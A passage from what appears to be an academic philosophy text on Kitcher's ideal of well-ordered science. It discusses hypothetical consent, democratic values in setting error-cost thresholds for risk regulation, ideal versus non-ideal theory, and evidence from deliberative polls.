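This last point weakens some parts of Kitcher's ideal more than others. The voters who set their ratio at 40 did so because they underestimated the deaths from withholding a drug. They count every death equally, and with the correct figure that principle gives a ratio of 4. An official who attributes a ratio of 4 to them is treating them much as doctors treat the Jehovah's Witness, since she works from a commitment they have. But when she attributes to a selfish voter the ratio he would favour if he cared about his neighbours as much as himself, she replaces his values instead of applying them. The patient analogy therefore gives some support to tutoring but very little to mutual engagement.

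A remark Ronald Dworkin made about Rawls in 1975 underlies Keren's argument. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a pale form of an actual one. Signing a contract gives me a reason to do something I might otherwise have had no reason to do, but the mere fact that I would have signed it does not. An imagined agreement can at most help me see reasons I already had.

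One might worry that this argument also counts against the authority of real majorities, since they too choose badly and impose their values on minorities. Keren replies that a community may well have a right to govern itself, but that it exercises this right by actually deciding, not by anyone working out what it would have decided.

### Whether the case for democracy carries over

In 2001 Kitcher defended his ideal by pointing out that people in democratic societies take democratic ideals for granted. Keren thinks this argument is insufficient. Everyone also values truth, yet Kitcher denies that science should simply pursue truth, and we value other things besides democracy. Keren therefore asks why democracy is worth having, and whether those reasons apply to a vote that never takes place.

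Some of the reasons concern its effects. John Stuart Mill thought that taking part in public decisions improves the character of citizens, and citizens don't take part when an official only imagines their vote. With error costs, real residents also give officials a reason to be careful beforehand that imagined residents can't, because real residents can vote out officials who they think have exposed them to too much risk.

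Keren considers equality more promising, but argues that it does not support the ideal either. Some egalitarian principles require a fair distribution of goods, which an imagined electorate might not choose because its choice depends on what its members happen to want. Other principles require equal political power, but people with equal power might adopt a general rule for their institutions that does not give everyone an equal say in each later decision. A utilitarian rule, for example, could give more say to those with more at stake. Keren applies this to research of purely intellectual interest, where he thinks the scientists who pursue it have the most at stake.

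The same reasoning favours the people in danger when weighing errors. Suppose 100 people live beside a chemical plant and 900 people elsewhere buy what it makes. A missed danger would do 90 units of harm to each neighbour, or 9,000 in total, and a false alarm would cost each customer 1 unit in higher prices, or 900 in total. A rule that counts every unit equally therefore gives a ratio of 10 and a threshold of about 0.09. But if all 1,000 people have an equal vote and the customers want a ratio of 2, the customers' majority sets the threshold at about 0.33. A plant with a 0.1 probability of being dangerous would then stay open, although the first rule would close it.

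Keren's argument about property rights applies less well to choices about risk. He says that people who have a right to their property may spend it on research that no majority, real or imagined, would have chosen. This is plausible for a billionaire who wants to pay for a telescope. But a manufacturer that sets a low ratio for its own plant is also deciding how much danger other people will live with, and its property rights do not entitle it to make that decision.

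Kitcher might reply that mutually engaged customers would listen to the neighbours and never insist on a ratio of 2. They might settle on 10 or more. But the neighbours' claim to a lower threshold then seems to rest on the harm they would suffer, and it is hard to see what the imagined vote adds.

Kitcher's 2011 account of ethics offers a reason to defer to an imagined agreement. If there are no ethical truths apart from what an ideal conversation would endorse, then the deliberators' endorsement makes a ratio right rather than just indicating that it is. Keren objects that the conversation might endorse a principle such as utilitarianism, which could then require an unequal say over science. This objection is weaker than he suggests, because deliberators who accepted the principle would presumably endorse the unequal say as well. If they decided, for instance, that the 100 neighbours should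 set the ratio for the plant, they would have indirectly approved the ratio the neighbours chose. However, anyone who rejects Kitcher's account of ethics still needs another reason to defer to imagined deliberators.

### Two defences of hypothetical consent

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out a general form of the suspicion that an imagined vote adds nothing. Suppose an action is permissible because a person would have consented to it, and she would have consented for certain reasons. Then those reasons make the action permissible, and her hypothetical consent seems to add nothing.

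Enoch thinks the last step can fail. An unconscious patient might have agreed to a transfusion because she fears death, trusts doctors or wants to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor does not need to know which. If the transfusion is permissible whatever her reason would have been, then her hypothetical consent itself matters. Enoch compares this with explanations in biology, where it may matter that a substance dissolves in water but not which physical structure makes it soluble.

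The defence does not easily apply to Kitcher's ideal, because we do care why his deliberators would agree. He makes them informed and mutually engaged so that they respond to the right considerations. If they settled on a ratio of 10 because they were tired of talking, their agreement would have little authority. Enoch has a similar doubt about theories that appeal to what citizens would accept if they were rational.

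He also distinguishes two reasons for wanting people's consent. Suppose two patients refuse a transfusion, one because of her religion and the other because he is terrified of needles and wishes he were not. If both lose consciousness, giving blood to the second seems acceptable, but giving it to the first violates a commitment central to who she is. Enoch calls the concern to avoid such violations *non-alienation*. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, published by Bioethics Today, reports Brudney's related view that a patient's hypothetical decision may be nearly decisive or count for little, depending on how authentic it is.

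The other reason is *sovereignty*, which means having the last word. Enoch's daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but it is his dinner, and what he would have decided in other circumstances doesn't matter. He concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for non-alienation, but never the concern for sovereignty. Since political authority is largely a matter of who gets to decide, he calls attempts to base it on hypothetical consent "hopeless". He concedes that matching everyone's deep commitments would count in favour of a political arrangement.

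An agency that sets a ratio in line with the residents' deepest values therefore has some defence, but it has no answer to a resident who wanted a share in the decision. People not yet born cannot make the final decision, so excluding them is not a slight in the same way. But they also have no commitments yet for anyone to consult. They resemble a patient about whom the doctors know nothing. Doctors consider such a patient's best interests instead of guessing what he would have said.

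David Estlund takes another approach in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*. He observes that we can have moral obligations without agreeing to them, as when we come across someone who needs help. Many people think a duty to obey is an exception that requires consent. They also accept that consent is sometimes void, such as when someone obtains it by threats. Estlund's theory of *normative consent* holds that a refusal can be void too. If it would be wrong for you to refuse to accept someone's authority, your refusal has no effect, and you have the same duty to obey as if you had agreed. For example, if a nurse at a train crash asks an unhurt passenger to follow her instructions, and it would be wrong for him to refuse, he has a duty to obey her even if he refuses.

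An obvious objection is that nobody asks most citizens for their consent, so they have not wrongly refused anything. *Normative consent and authority* answers it by considering people who were never asked but would have acted wrongly if they had been asked and refused.

This would help Kitcher if it were wrong to reject the ratio that ideal deliberators would choose. But it is hardly wrong to hold out for a ratio of 30 when they would have chosen 20, though it may well be wrong for a manufacturer to reject every limit on the risk to its neighbours. Usually we can say at most that people should accept some reasonable common ratio, which is a reason to obey whatever institution has actually set one. Enoch thinks Estlund's theory is especially open to the charge that the consent is redundant, because whatever makes the refusal wrong may also explain the duty. Edmundson (2011) argues that such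 consent has too few of the virtues of real consent to establish political obligation.

### What informed opinion can reveal

Keren still wants to know what an informed public would think, but for a different purpose. He points out that if policy only had to match what an informed public would decide, it would not matter whether people learned about science from Fox News or Scientific American, as long as officials could work out that decision. He considers this conclusion a serious mistake because widespread false belief, much of it caused by deliberate manipulation, threatens the legitimacy of democracies.

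When scientists and the public disagree, neither side can easily tell why, because they differ in both knowledge and interests. A citizen may suspect that the experts are protecting their own interests, while the experts may assume that she has not understood. Informed citizens share the public's interests but have knowledge closer to the scientists', so their opinion can help show whether the disagreement comes from knowledge or from interests.

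Suppose toxicologists favour a ratio of 5 for a chemical and the public, when surveyed, favours 60. If a sample of citizens moves to 8 after studying the question, the public has reason to think that its disagreement with the toxicologists came mostly from ignorance. If the sample moves only to 55, the toxicologists should look for another explanation. Perhaps people do not trust them, or the toxicologists would lose more from a false alarm than other people would. A result of 30 would suggest some of each. These inferences depend on the quality of the tutoring, since a sample might move to 8 because its tutors passed on their values along with the facts.

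An imagined agreement can still help us check our own views. Keren compares learning what ideal deliberators would conclude with learning what any other well-informed person thinks, and his 2013 paper suggests that each of us could use ideal deliberation in this way. If I discovered that mutually engaged deliberators would reject my view of what science should do, I would not be obliged to give it up, but I should check whether I had ignored somebody's interests or given too much weight to my own.

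### Using the values people actually hold

A scientist who has to report a result still needs to know which ratio to use. On the *democratic-values view*, the main alternative to Kitcher's ideal, she should use the values of the public or its representatives. Schroeder defends this view in *Democratic Values* as a foundation for trust in science. One of his examples is the Global Burden of Disease Study, which in 1996 attributed 10.5 per cent of the world's disease burden to psychiatric conditions. The study discounted future losses of health and gave extra weight to losses in the middle years of life. Without these two adjustments, the figure drops to 5.6 per cent. The study's researchers acknowledged that both adjustments were value judgments.

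Few readers could trace the effect of such choices, even if scientists disclosed them all. Schroeder thinks disclosure alone would often give people a reason for distrust. He also doesn't want people to rely only on scientists who share their values, because each political side would end up with its own science. He proposes that scientists base their main results on democratic values, and add a separate analysis based on other values if they wish. His proposal covers standards of evidence, and he would generally leave the choice of research topics to scientists, whereas Kitcher's 2001 ideal covered the choice of topics but not standards of evidence.

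Schroeder's proposal has a better claim to authority than Kitcher's. A citizen whose values lose has at least contributed them to a real process, which many political theorists think gives the result some legitimacy for her. Schroeder imagines that Sally is far more cautious about her health than most people, and that a study based on democratic values finds a pesticide safe. He thinks she should accept that the government may permit it, but that she may reasonably ignore the study when she decides what to spray in her own garden. This is close to Enoch's distinction, since the public has a say over what the government permits but not over what Sally uses in her garden.

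The view still idealizes to some extent. Schroeder would have scientists set aside unjust values and correct, or "launder", those that are unrefined or rest on false beliefs. He suggests that scientific societies could commission studies of what the public would value if it were informed. In a related paper, *Using Democratic Values in Science*, Schroeder (2016) applies the view only where the public's values are informed and substantively reasonable. Scientists would therefore use some values that nobody had actually endorsed, and to that extent Dworkin's objection applies here too.

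How much this matters depends on the size of the correction. Moving the misinformed voters from 40 to 4 leaves their principle intact, but replacing their ratio with one that people would reach only after long deliberation comes close to the imagined decisions that Keren criticises. Unlike Kitcher, though, Schroeder does not require anyone to have a concern for others that they lack, and sometimes he needs only a rough idea of what the public wants. He notes that tobacco companies were clearly demanding more proof than the public would have wanted when they kept saying that nobody had proved the link between smoking and lung cancer.

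### The burden on scientists who disagree

In the same 2016 paper Schroeder raises an objection to his own view. Scientists who studied whether dioxin causes cancer had some liver samples with tumours that they could not clearly classify as malignant or benign. Calling them malignant would make dioxin look more dangerous and probably lead to stricter regulation. Suppose a scientist cares far more about public health than about sparing industry from regulation, but the public has the opposite priorities. Because neither classification is scientifically better, the democratic-values view requires her to classify the doubtful samples as benign, which tilts the evidence towards a policy she opposes.

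Doctors seem to face the same demand. Schroeder imagines Jane, who went into palliative care to spare dying people pain. Her patient John wants to stay lucid even if he is in agony, so she has to tell him plainly how the drugs would cloud his mind, although she knows he will then refuse them. Few people would think Jane has a serious complaint, because the decision is John's alone. The dioxin scientist, however, is also a citizen, so her government should take her views into account and acts partly on her behalf. This gives her a complaint against a real majority. Keren used a similar difference between a patient and a public to deny authority to an imagined majority.

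Schroeder thinks the burden on scientists is real but probably justified. Many societies restrict the political speech of people in important positions. American judges, for example, may not publicly endorse candidates. The scientist's loss of influence may also let the public make better-informed choices and may increase trust in science.

*Democratic Values Do Not Secure Trust* disputes the claim about trust, arguing that in a polarized society the side that loses a vote will often have reason to doubt, like the tribes of the Flathead Reservation, that scientists' recommendations serve its interests. The paper's example is the management of wolves around Yellowstone National Park. After the government reintroduced wolves in 1995, people came from far away to watch them, while many hunters and ranchers in the surrounding states saw them as competitors for elk and a threat to cattle. In 2021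 Montana's legislature ordered a reduction in the state's wolves, and a commission nominated by the elected governor allowed neck snares and bait. The paper argues that the state's population models probably overestimate the number of wolves and underestimate the effect of hunting, both errors that favor hunters. The process included elections, public hearings and many written comments, but it left the two sides as hostile as before.

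The case is stronger against Schroeder's hopes for trust than against the authority of the vote. A wolf-watcher in Montana may think the law disgraceful and still accept that the legislature was entitled to pass it. But many people who come to watch the wolves presumably live in other states and had no vote in Montana.

Schroeder acknowledges that his view has a problem about which population's values should count, particularly in research with international relevance, and leaves it for later work. This is a large gap when weighing the harms of error, because counting harm abroad can raise the ratio of those harms enough to reverse a verdict. People abroad cannot vote in the scientists' country, so the scientists cannot tell them that they lost a fair vote.

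## How an unreachable ideal can guide a choice

Since the mid-2000s, political philosophers have argued about whether *ideal theory*, the attempt to describe a perfectly just society, helps anyone improve an unjust one. The same question applies to Kitcher's account, because he framed it in line with Rawls's project and, as Larroulet Philippi notes, echoed Rawls when he warned that reform without an ideal would be a leap in the dark. Even if nobody can work out everything the deliberators would decide, imagining their conversation might still help a regulator choose between two thresholds.

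### The dispute over ideal theory

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes *abstraction*, which leaves facts out, from *idealization*, which assumes things that are false. A road map abstracts when it omits the trees, but it idealizes when it shows every road as level, which could mislead a cyclist planning a day's ride. The threshold formula abstracts from who made a system and what it is for. It also began with an idealization, that correct verdicts have no downsides, but redefining M and F removed it. Kitcher idealizes his deliberators much more heavily. He assumes that they understand every line of research, decide instantly and devote themselves to one another's wishes, which no redefinition can make true of real people.

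Rawls thought that philosophers should begin with perfect justice because it gives reformers a long-term goal and a systematic way to understand present injustices. A. John Simmons defended this order in 2010 by comparing reform to crossing a range of mountains. Climbers who want to reach the highest peak should not just take the nearest uphill slope, since it may lead to a lower summit. An agency could make this mistake by giving drug companies seats on the panel that sets its thresholds in return for their test data. With the data, it would judge drugs better this year, but the companies could block a fairer panel later.

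David Estlund argues that people's unwillingness to meet a requirement does not cancel it, even if a goal may seem pointless when people will never reach it. A man who dumps rubbish beside the road cannot excuse himself by saying he is too selfish to take it to the tip, and the excuse is no better if everyone is equally selfish. This is a good answer to the complaint that real people will never care about strangers as much as mutual engagement requires. It helps less with tutoring, because selfishness is not what prevents people from understanding every science. It also shows only that a standard may be correct, and Estlund accepts that a correct standard may be a poor basis for planning if people will not meet it.

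Sen doubts that reformers need the standard. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) quotes his claim that identifying fully just arrangements is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for guiding policy choices. As Valentini summarises his complaint, we want a theory of justice to help us advance justice in the real world. Sen gives the example that we can compare two lower mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest. Larroulet Philippi applies the point to Kitcher. We can recognise a reduction in gender discrimination as an improvement without knowing what perfect justice looks like, and knowing this would not always tell us whether a change had brought us closer to it.

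Thresholds illustrate both halves of Sen's claim. If we know that the ideal threshold is below 0.05, we know that 0.05 is better than 0.20, because an agency using 0.20 makes every mistake it would make with 0.05, and others too. We do not need to know whether the ideal is 0.04 or 0.004.

Suppose the agency knows that the ideal is exactly 0.02, which corresponds to an error-cost ratio of 49, and has to choose between thresholds of 0.001 and 0.06. With the lower threshold, it will condemn harmless-looking systems, such as those with a 0.01 probability of danger. If a false alarm costs one unit, each of these mistakes has an expected cost of 0.5 units. With the higher threshold, it will pass systems with a 0.04 probability of danger, at an expected cost of 1 unit each. The lower threshold is better if the agency sees equal numbers of both kinds of system, but the higher one is better if it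 sees ten of the first kind for each of the second. The agency therefore needs to know which systems it will be judging as well as the ideal.

Charles Mills argued in 2005 that ideal theory can do harm. As Hilligardt and Wilholt explain, he objected to idealized models of society, not to ideals in the sense of desirable states of affairs. In his view, such models leave out "realities crucial to our comprehension of the actual workings of injustice", and philosophers should ask who benefits from an idealization. For example, a regulator who imagines a manufacturer and its neighbours listening to one another with sympathy may forget to ask who paid for the neighbours' expert, or why half of the neighbours stayed away.

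Kitcher has used the ideal to condemn the neglect of diseases of the poor, so it need not hide injustice. But he could do so only because he already knew how funders distributed research money and who fell ill. Someone who studied only the ideal deliberation would never have found the problem, so Mills's warning still applies to anyone who treats the ideal as a substitute for studying the actual society.

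Wiens (2012), in *Prescribing Institutions Without Ideal Theory*, proposes to design institutions without an ideal. He compares the task to building a house. An architect decides how wide the windows should be, and an engineer works out what beam would carry the load above them. If no beam would, the architect has to change the drawings. Wiens thinks philosophers have concentrated on the architect's job, checking whether a proposed institution fits ideal principles and paying too little attention to whether it would survive the pressures on it.

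Wiens's main example is Allen Buchanan's proposal that international law should recognise a new state only if it respects human rights, is minimally democratic and did not usurp a legitimate state. He objects that governments would have to adopt the reform, and that many have little reason to do so, either because they abuse rights themselves or because they need resources from governments that do. He does not dispute that the present practice is unjust. He recommends *institutional failure analysis*, which means identifying the causes of an actual bad outcome and then looking for changes that would prevent it.

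This method would help a safety agency with some of its choices. Suppose that among every 1,000 systems it judges, the agency misses 8 dangers and raises 100 false alarms, and investigators discover that manufacturers choose which test results to submit. If making them submit everything would cut the errors to 5 and 80, the agency can see that it should do so without consulting an ideal. But it might also consider lowering its threshold, which would cut the missed dangers from 8 to 2 and raise the false alarms from 100 to 250. Avoiding 6 missed dangers is worth 150 extra false alarms only if a missed danger is more than 25 times as bad as a false alarm. Investigators can supply the numbers of errors, but they cannot learn how many false alarms a missed danger is worth by studying what caused those errors.

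Wiens (2015), in *Against Ideal Guidance*, goes further, arguing that ideals contribute nothing to our understanding of the principles we should satisfy in unjust conditions. Philosophers identify an ideal by asking which arrangement best realises basic values such as liberty and equality. Anyone who has those values can apply them directly to the real options, so the ideal is redundant. The argument is less effective against Kitcher, who turned to deliberation because he thought no individual could supply a scale of values. But this also leaves him without a scale for judging how far a real threshold falls short of the ideal.

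### When meeting more conditions makes matters worse

When an ideal is out of reach, meeting as many of its conditions as possible can make things worse. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this for economic efficiency in 1956 with their *theorem of the second best*. If an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for full efficiency, meeting all the others is not in general the best course, and meeting more of them may be worse than meeting fewer.

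For example, suppose one company makes all of a country's paint and pollutes a river without paying for the damage. It keeps the price high by making less paint than competing firms would. Breaking up the company would remove one source of inefficiency, but the new firms would make more paint and cause more pollution. A government that cannot tax the pollution may do better to leave the monopoly alone.

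Tutoring and mutual engagement can interact in a similar way. For example, a panel made up mostly of city residents might have to set the threshold for judging automatic control systems for a dam. A false alarm would cost the city 1 unit in more expensive electricity. A missed danger would do 4 units of harm to the city and 45 to the villages below the dam. Counting all harm equally gives a ratio of 49 and a threshold of 0.02, which we can treat as the ideal for now. Before tutoring, the panel believes that a missed danger would do 19 units of harm to the city and only about 13 to the villages. Without mutual engagement, it counts only the harm to the city.

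| Conditions met | Harm from a missed danger, as the panel counts it | Ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19 to the city | 19 | 0.05 |
| Tutoring alone | 4 to the city | 4 | 0.20 |
| Mutual engagement alone | 19 to the city, 13 to the villages | 32 | 0.03 |
| Both | 4 to the city, 45 to the villages | 49 | 0.02 |

Tutoring alone makes matters worse. The panel's exaggerated fear for the city had accidentally protected the villages, and tutoring removes that fear without making the panel care about the villagers. The panel would previously have rejected a control system with a 0.1 probability of being dangerous, with an expected loss of 0.9 units. It now accepts the system, and the expected loss rises to 4.9 units.

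The order of reform therefore matters. If the panel becomes mutually engaged first and learns the facts afterwards, its threshold moves from 0.05 to 0.03 and then to 0.02, improving each time. In the opposite order, the threshold rises to 0.20 before falling to 0.02. Simmons's climbers would sometimes descend to reach a higher peak, and here we can calculate whether the descent is worthwhile. Say the panel judges two systems a year, with probabilities of danger of 0.1 and 0.04. Compared with staying at 0.05, each year at 0.20 adds 4 units of loss, because the panel wrongly accepts the first system. Each year at 0.02 removes 1 unit, because it correctly rejects the second. The panel would need four years at 0.02 to make up for each year at 0.20, and if mutual engagement never came, it would never recover the loss. The worse order is probably easier to arrange, since briefing a panel is easier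 than making its members care about strangers.

The example shows only that tutoring alone can do harm. Tutoring would have helped the voters who underestimated how many patients would die without a drug, because they already counted every death equally. But we cannot infer that one threshold is better than another just because the people who set it met more of Kitcher's conditions.

Kitcher's defenders can object that this is the wrong way to measure closeness to the ideal. If we read well-ordered science as an ideal-answer, we should compare the panel's threshold with the deliberators' threshold, not the panel with the deliberators. By that standard, if the deliberators would choose 0.02, a panel that chooses 0.05 is closer to the ideal than one that chooses 0.20. The objection is correct, but the standard is hard to apply in practice, because an observer can't measure the distance between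 the thresholds without knowing what the deliberators would have chosen. The observer can check whether a panel was thoroughly briefed, but that is an unreliable guide to the quality of its threshold.

### Five jobs for an ideal

Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, asks separately whether perfect justice is a benchmark for comparing societies and whether it is a target for long-term reform. These two uses require different knowledge. A regulator might use Kitcher's ideal for at least five purposes.

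| Job | The regulator's question | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Which threshold should we work towards? | Roughly where the ideal threshold lies, and a safe route to it |
| Measure of distance | How far are we from the ideal? | The ideal threshold, and how much harm departures from it do |
| Ranking | Which of these two thresholds is better? | Which one the deliberators would prefer |
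| Ruling out | Is this threshold unacceptable? | That the deliberators would reject it on every reasonable account of their values |
| Prompt | Whose interests have we overlooked? | Who would take part, and what each stands to gain or lose |

Kitcher offers his ideal mainly as a target, but it is poorly suited to that role. Nobody knows what the ideal research agenda would be. A regulator may be able to estimate the ideal threshold within a range, but she also needs a way to approach it that does not make things worse in the meantime. Karl Popper also argued that people may change distant political goals before they reach them, and the steps already taken may then lead in the wrong direction. The deliberators' threshold for dam controls, for example, would change if engineers built a flood barrier or more people moved into the villages. A regulator can still use the ideal to choose a direction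 when every plausible threshold is lower than her own. She should be much more reluctant to accept years of worse decisions to reach a particular figure.

Measuring the distance from the ideal requires even more knowledge. The regulator must know the ideal threshold and how to compare errors on either side of it, and that comparison depends on the systems she expects to judge. A score such as "80 per cent well-ordered" for the agency would therefore mean very little.

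Ranking is often easier, as Sen's argument suggests. To decide whether to accept 150 more false alarms in order to avoid 6 missed dangers, the regulator needs to know only whether the deliberators' ratio would be above 25. If a missed danger would drown a village and a false alarm would delay a small saving on electricity, she can be fairly confident that it would. If both errors would kill people, she may have no idea. She can therefore use Kitcher's ideal to rank some pairs of options, but she will need more information about people's values to rank others.

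The ideal works best as a prompt, because using it this way does not require predicting what the deliberators would decide. The regulator lists everyone the threshold would affect, including people abroad and people not yet born, and asks what each would say about the two kinds of error. On the dam panel, this would immediately have raised the question of the villages. She also does not need to believe that an imagined agreement has authority. The fact that 45 of the 49 units of harm would fall on the villagers is a reason to change the threshold, however she came to notice it.

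Mills's criticism is a reason not to rely on imagination alone in this exercise. Ideal deliberators would have included the tribes of the Flathead Reservation in decisions about bison, but imagining them there would not have revealed how the herd came to be on their land. The regulator has to find out the history of the people on her list, preferably by asking them. Even with a complete list, she still has to decide how much weight to give each interest, so she may find every neglected group and still not know where to set the threshold.

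### Ruling thresholds out

Kitcher's ideal is more demanding as a *ruling-out test*, under which a threshold fails if the deliberators would reject it under every reasonable way of filling in what Kitcher's description leaves open, such as how they would weigh harm to the poorest people. *Ideal Justice and Rational Dissent* (Hinsch 2011) attributes to Sen the view that people can reasonably reject any conception of ideal justice. This is a serious problem for someone who needs a single target. The ruling-out test allows for such disagreement, because a threshold fails only if it is unacceptable under all the rival conceptions.

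So far we have assumed that the deliberators judging dam controls would count every unit of harm equally. They might instead count harm to the poorer villagers double, giving priority to the worst off, which is one of the principles Larroulet Philippi thinks Kitcher cannot exclude. Or they might count the loss from a false alarm double, because the regulator would cause that loss herself rather than fail to prevent it. If they would accept a range of ratios as fair in each case, the results might be as follows.

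| Way of filling in the ideal | Exact ratio | Ratios they would accept | Thresholds they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all harm equally | 49 | 40 to 60 | 0.016 to 0.024 |
| Count harm to the villagers double | 94 | 80 to 110 | 0.009 to 0.012 |
| Count the cost of a false alarm double | 24.5 | 20 to 30 | 0.032 to 0.048 |

The threshold of 0.20, which the panel reached through tutoring alone, fails under all three. A threshold of 0.001, which implies a ratio of 999, would also fail under all three, because the test excludes excessive caution too. The panel's original threshold of 0.05 fails, but so narrowly that a small change in the estimates would make it pass, and a regulator should therefore not rely on that result.

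The threshold of 0.03 has a ratio of about 32, which is too high for the third group of deliberators and too low for the first, so it fails the test on a strict reading. But deliberators who were torn between the two principles might well choose it as a compromise. The test should therefore count reasonable compromises as further ways of filling in the ideal. In the example, it then rules out only thresholds above 0.048 or below 0.009.

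Knowing what deliberators would reject on every reasonable account is usually easier than knowing what they would choose on the correct one, because a single defect can be enough for rejection. For example, the ratio of 4 behind the threshold of 0.20 leaves out the villagers. To reject it, the regulator has to establish only that no reasonable account would leave them out, not how much priority the poor deserve. Ruling out a threshold also differs from finding systems on which people with different ratios agree, because a regulator can do it before she has a particular system to judge, and even if the people who reject the threshold would disagree about most systems.

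This result depends heavily on which weights count as reasonable. If it were reasonable to count harm to a villager at a thousandth of the same harm to a city resident, the ratio would be barely above 4, and 0.20 would pass. Kitcher's conditions set some limits. Tutoring excludes ways of filling in the ideal that depend on a factual mistake. Mutual engagement excludes weights that people could not defend to those who would bear the harm, and the city residents could hardly defend a weight of a thousandth to the villagers. Deliberators must also be consistent, so if they count harm to the poor double in one case, they need a reason not to do so in a similar one. We can apply these limits without knowing how the conversation would end.

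People will still disagree about borderline cases, and whoever decides them will have some power over the result. Mouffe would suspect officials of using the word to exclude opponents. An agency can reduce this danger by publishing a threshold it proposes to rule out and inviting anyone to defend it. One defence that meets the three requirements is enough to save the threshold, so the agency cannot exclude it merely because it prefers another principle. If no such defence appears, that is evidence against the threshold but not proof, since someone who could defend it may not have heard about the invitation.

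The test protects people better from a slanted choice of values than from slanted facts. A tutor who favoured one principle would have little effect, because the others would still count. But suppose the experts told everyone that a failure would do 5 units of harm to the villages instead of 45. The three exact ratios would fall to 9, 14 and 4.5, and the threshold of 0.20, with its ratio of 4, would probably pass. The regulator should therefore repeat the test with every estimate of harm that the evidence reasonably allows, and rule out only thresholds that fail every time. This makes the test more reliable, but it excludes fewer thresholds as the facts become more uncertain.

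A threshold that fails the test may still be the best one available. *A Little Reality is a Dangerous Thing* discusses what it calls the *bad effects criticism*, that putting ideal principles into practice in a non-ideal world could make things worse. If the regulator refused to use 0.20, the city council might replace her with someone who would use 0.5. In that case she should keep 0.20 while she argues for something lower. Every reasonable threshold in the example is below 0.05, so 0.20 is better than 0.5 on every account of the deliberators' values. If the council offered 0.005 instead, she could not rank the two in this way, because 0.20 is too high and 0.005 is too low. She would have to estimate how many systems each would lead her to misjudge, and how serious the mistakes would be.

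## What happens when citizens are briefed and deliberate

Since 1994, organisers have held dozens of events at which randomly chosen citizens study a public issue, question experts and discuss it with one another, usually over a weekend. In 2001 Kitcher thought nobody had the sociological information needed to judge his enlightened democracy, and these events supply some of it. They also test critics' assumptions about real deliberators, such as the assumption that the best-educated participants will lead the rest.

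Most of the evidence comes from *deliberative polls*, a format associated with James Fishkin. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues describe the method in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). Researchers first survey a random sample of people. The participants then receive briefing materials that a committee of people with differing views has checked for accuracy and balance. They meet in small groups, with moderators trained not to reveal their own opinions, and agree on questions for panels of experts who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the original questionnaire again, in confidence. Where possible, a control group answers the questionnaire both times without attending.

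Participants in a deliberative poll do not vote or try to reach a common decision, whereas in a citizens' jury up to two dozen people try to agree on a recommendation. A deliberative poll therefore imitates the stages of Kitcher's ideal in which people learn the facts and explain their wishes to one another, but not the stage in which they combine those wishes. If Ruth, Samir and Tove gave their error-cost ratios in a poll, someone would still have to combine them.

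### Separating briefing from discussion

Comparing participants with a control group measures the effect of the whole event, but doesn't separate the effect of the reading beforehand from that of the meeting. *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, describes a 2002 experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, that separated the two. The researchers interviewed 1,032 people, of whom 133 took part. All of them received briefing materials on two local issues, expanding an airport and sharing property tax from new commercial developments. Half the groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed the tax first.

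The researchers surveyed everyone again after the first session. People who had discussed the tax had changed their views on it dramatically, while those who had received the same materials but had not yet discussed it had not changed theirs. Discussing the airport had a smaller effect, probably because the participants already knew the arguments. In the preceding year, the most popular local newspaper had published 74 articles on the airport and had mentioned the tax only seven times.

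Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, report a larger experiment in Tanzania, which had recently discovered natural gas worth roughly fifteen times its annual national income. They surveyed 2,001 adults about what the country should do with the gas. They showed 702 of them, chosen at random, a half-hour video on the arguments for and against various policies, and invited a random 401 of those to a two-day deliberation in Dar es Salaam, which 370 attended. Some weeks later they reached 93 per cent of the original sample by telephone.

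The table measures the changes in units of standard deviation, which is based on how widely people's answers varied at the start. An increase of 0.3 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 62nd percentile.

| Measure | Video only | Video and deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting the gas | No significant change | Up nearly 0.3 |
| Support for saving the revenue | No significant change | No significant change |
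| Support for paying cash to households | No significant change | Down about 0.3 |
| Support for social services over infrastructure | No significant change | Up about 0.3 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | No significant change | Up 0.14 |
| Knowledge about the gas | Up 0.13 | Up over 0.3 |

The video taught people something without changing what they wanted. If Kitcher's tutoring consisted only of handing out facts, these two experiments would suggest that it does very little. But neither experiment isolates the effect of discussion among citizens, because the people who deliberated also questioned experts. To find out whether the discussion or the experts changed people's minds, researchers would need another group that questioned the experts without holding a discussion.

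### How far opinions move, and whether they stay there

The largest shifts in opinion come from America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019, with a control group of 844. Participants considered 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Fishkin and colleagues classify 26 of these as extremely polarised, meaning that most Republicans and most Democrats were on opposite sides, with at least 15 per cent of each party at the far end of its side of the scale.

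The share of Republicans who wanted the country to accept fewer refugees fell from 65 per cent before the weekend to 34 per cent after it. Their support for the programme that protects people brought to the country illegally as children rose from 36 to 61 per cent. The control group hardly changed. The comparison with the control group matters most for participants who started at 10 on the ten-point scale, because they could move in only one direction and some would probably have given a milder answer the second time even without the weekend.

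Opinions on other proposals barely changed. Republicans rated a Green New Deal of investment in infrastructure and renewable energy 3.5 out of 10 on average beforehand and just under 3 afterwards, while Democrats stayed close to 8. The direction of change also varied by issue, with participants moving to the left on immigration and to the right on the economy.

The results in Tanzania would have been hard to guess too. The International Growth Centre's *Can deliberative democracy cure Tanzania's resource curse?* reports that 72 per cent of Tanzanians wanted to spend the gas revenue sooner rather than later. Participants' preference for spending did not decline after they learned how booms and busts had damaged other countries, although this might be expected to make them more cautious. All this suggests that even the organisers of a real panel find out what informed people would decide only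 by holding it, which supports Larroulet Philippi's claim that nobody can work this out by reasoning alone.

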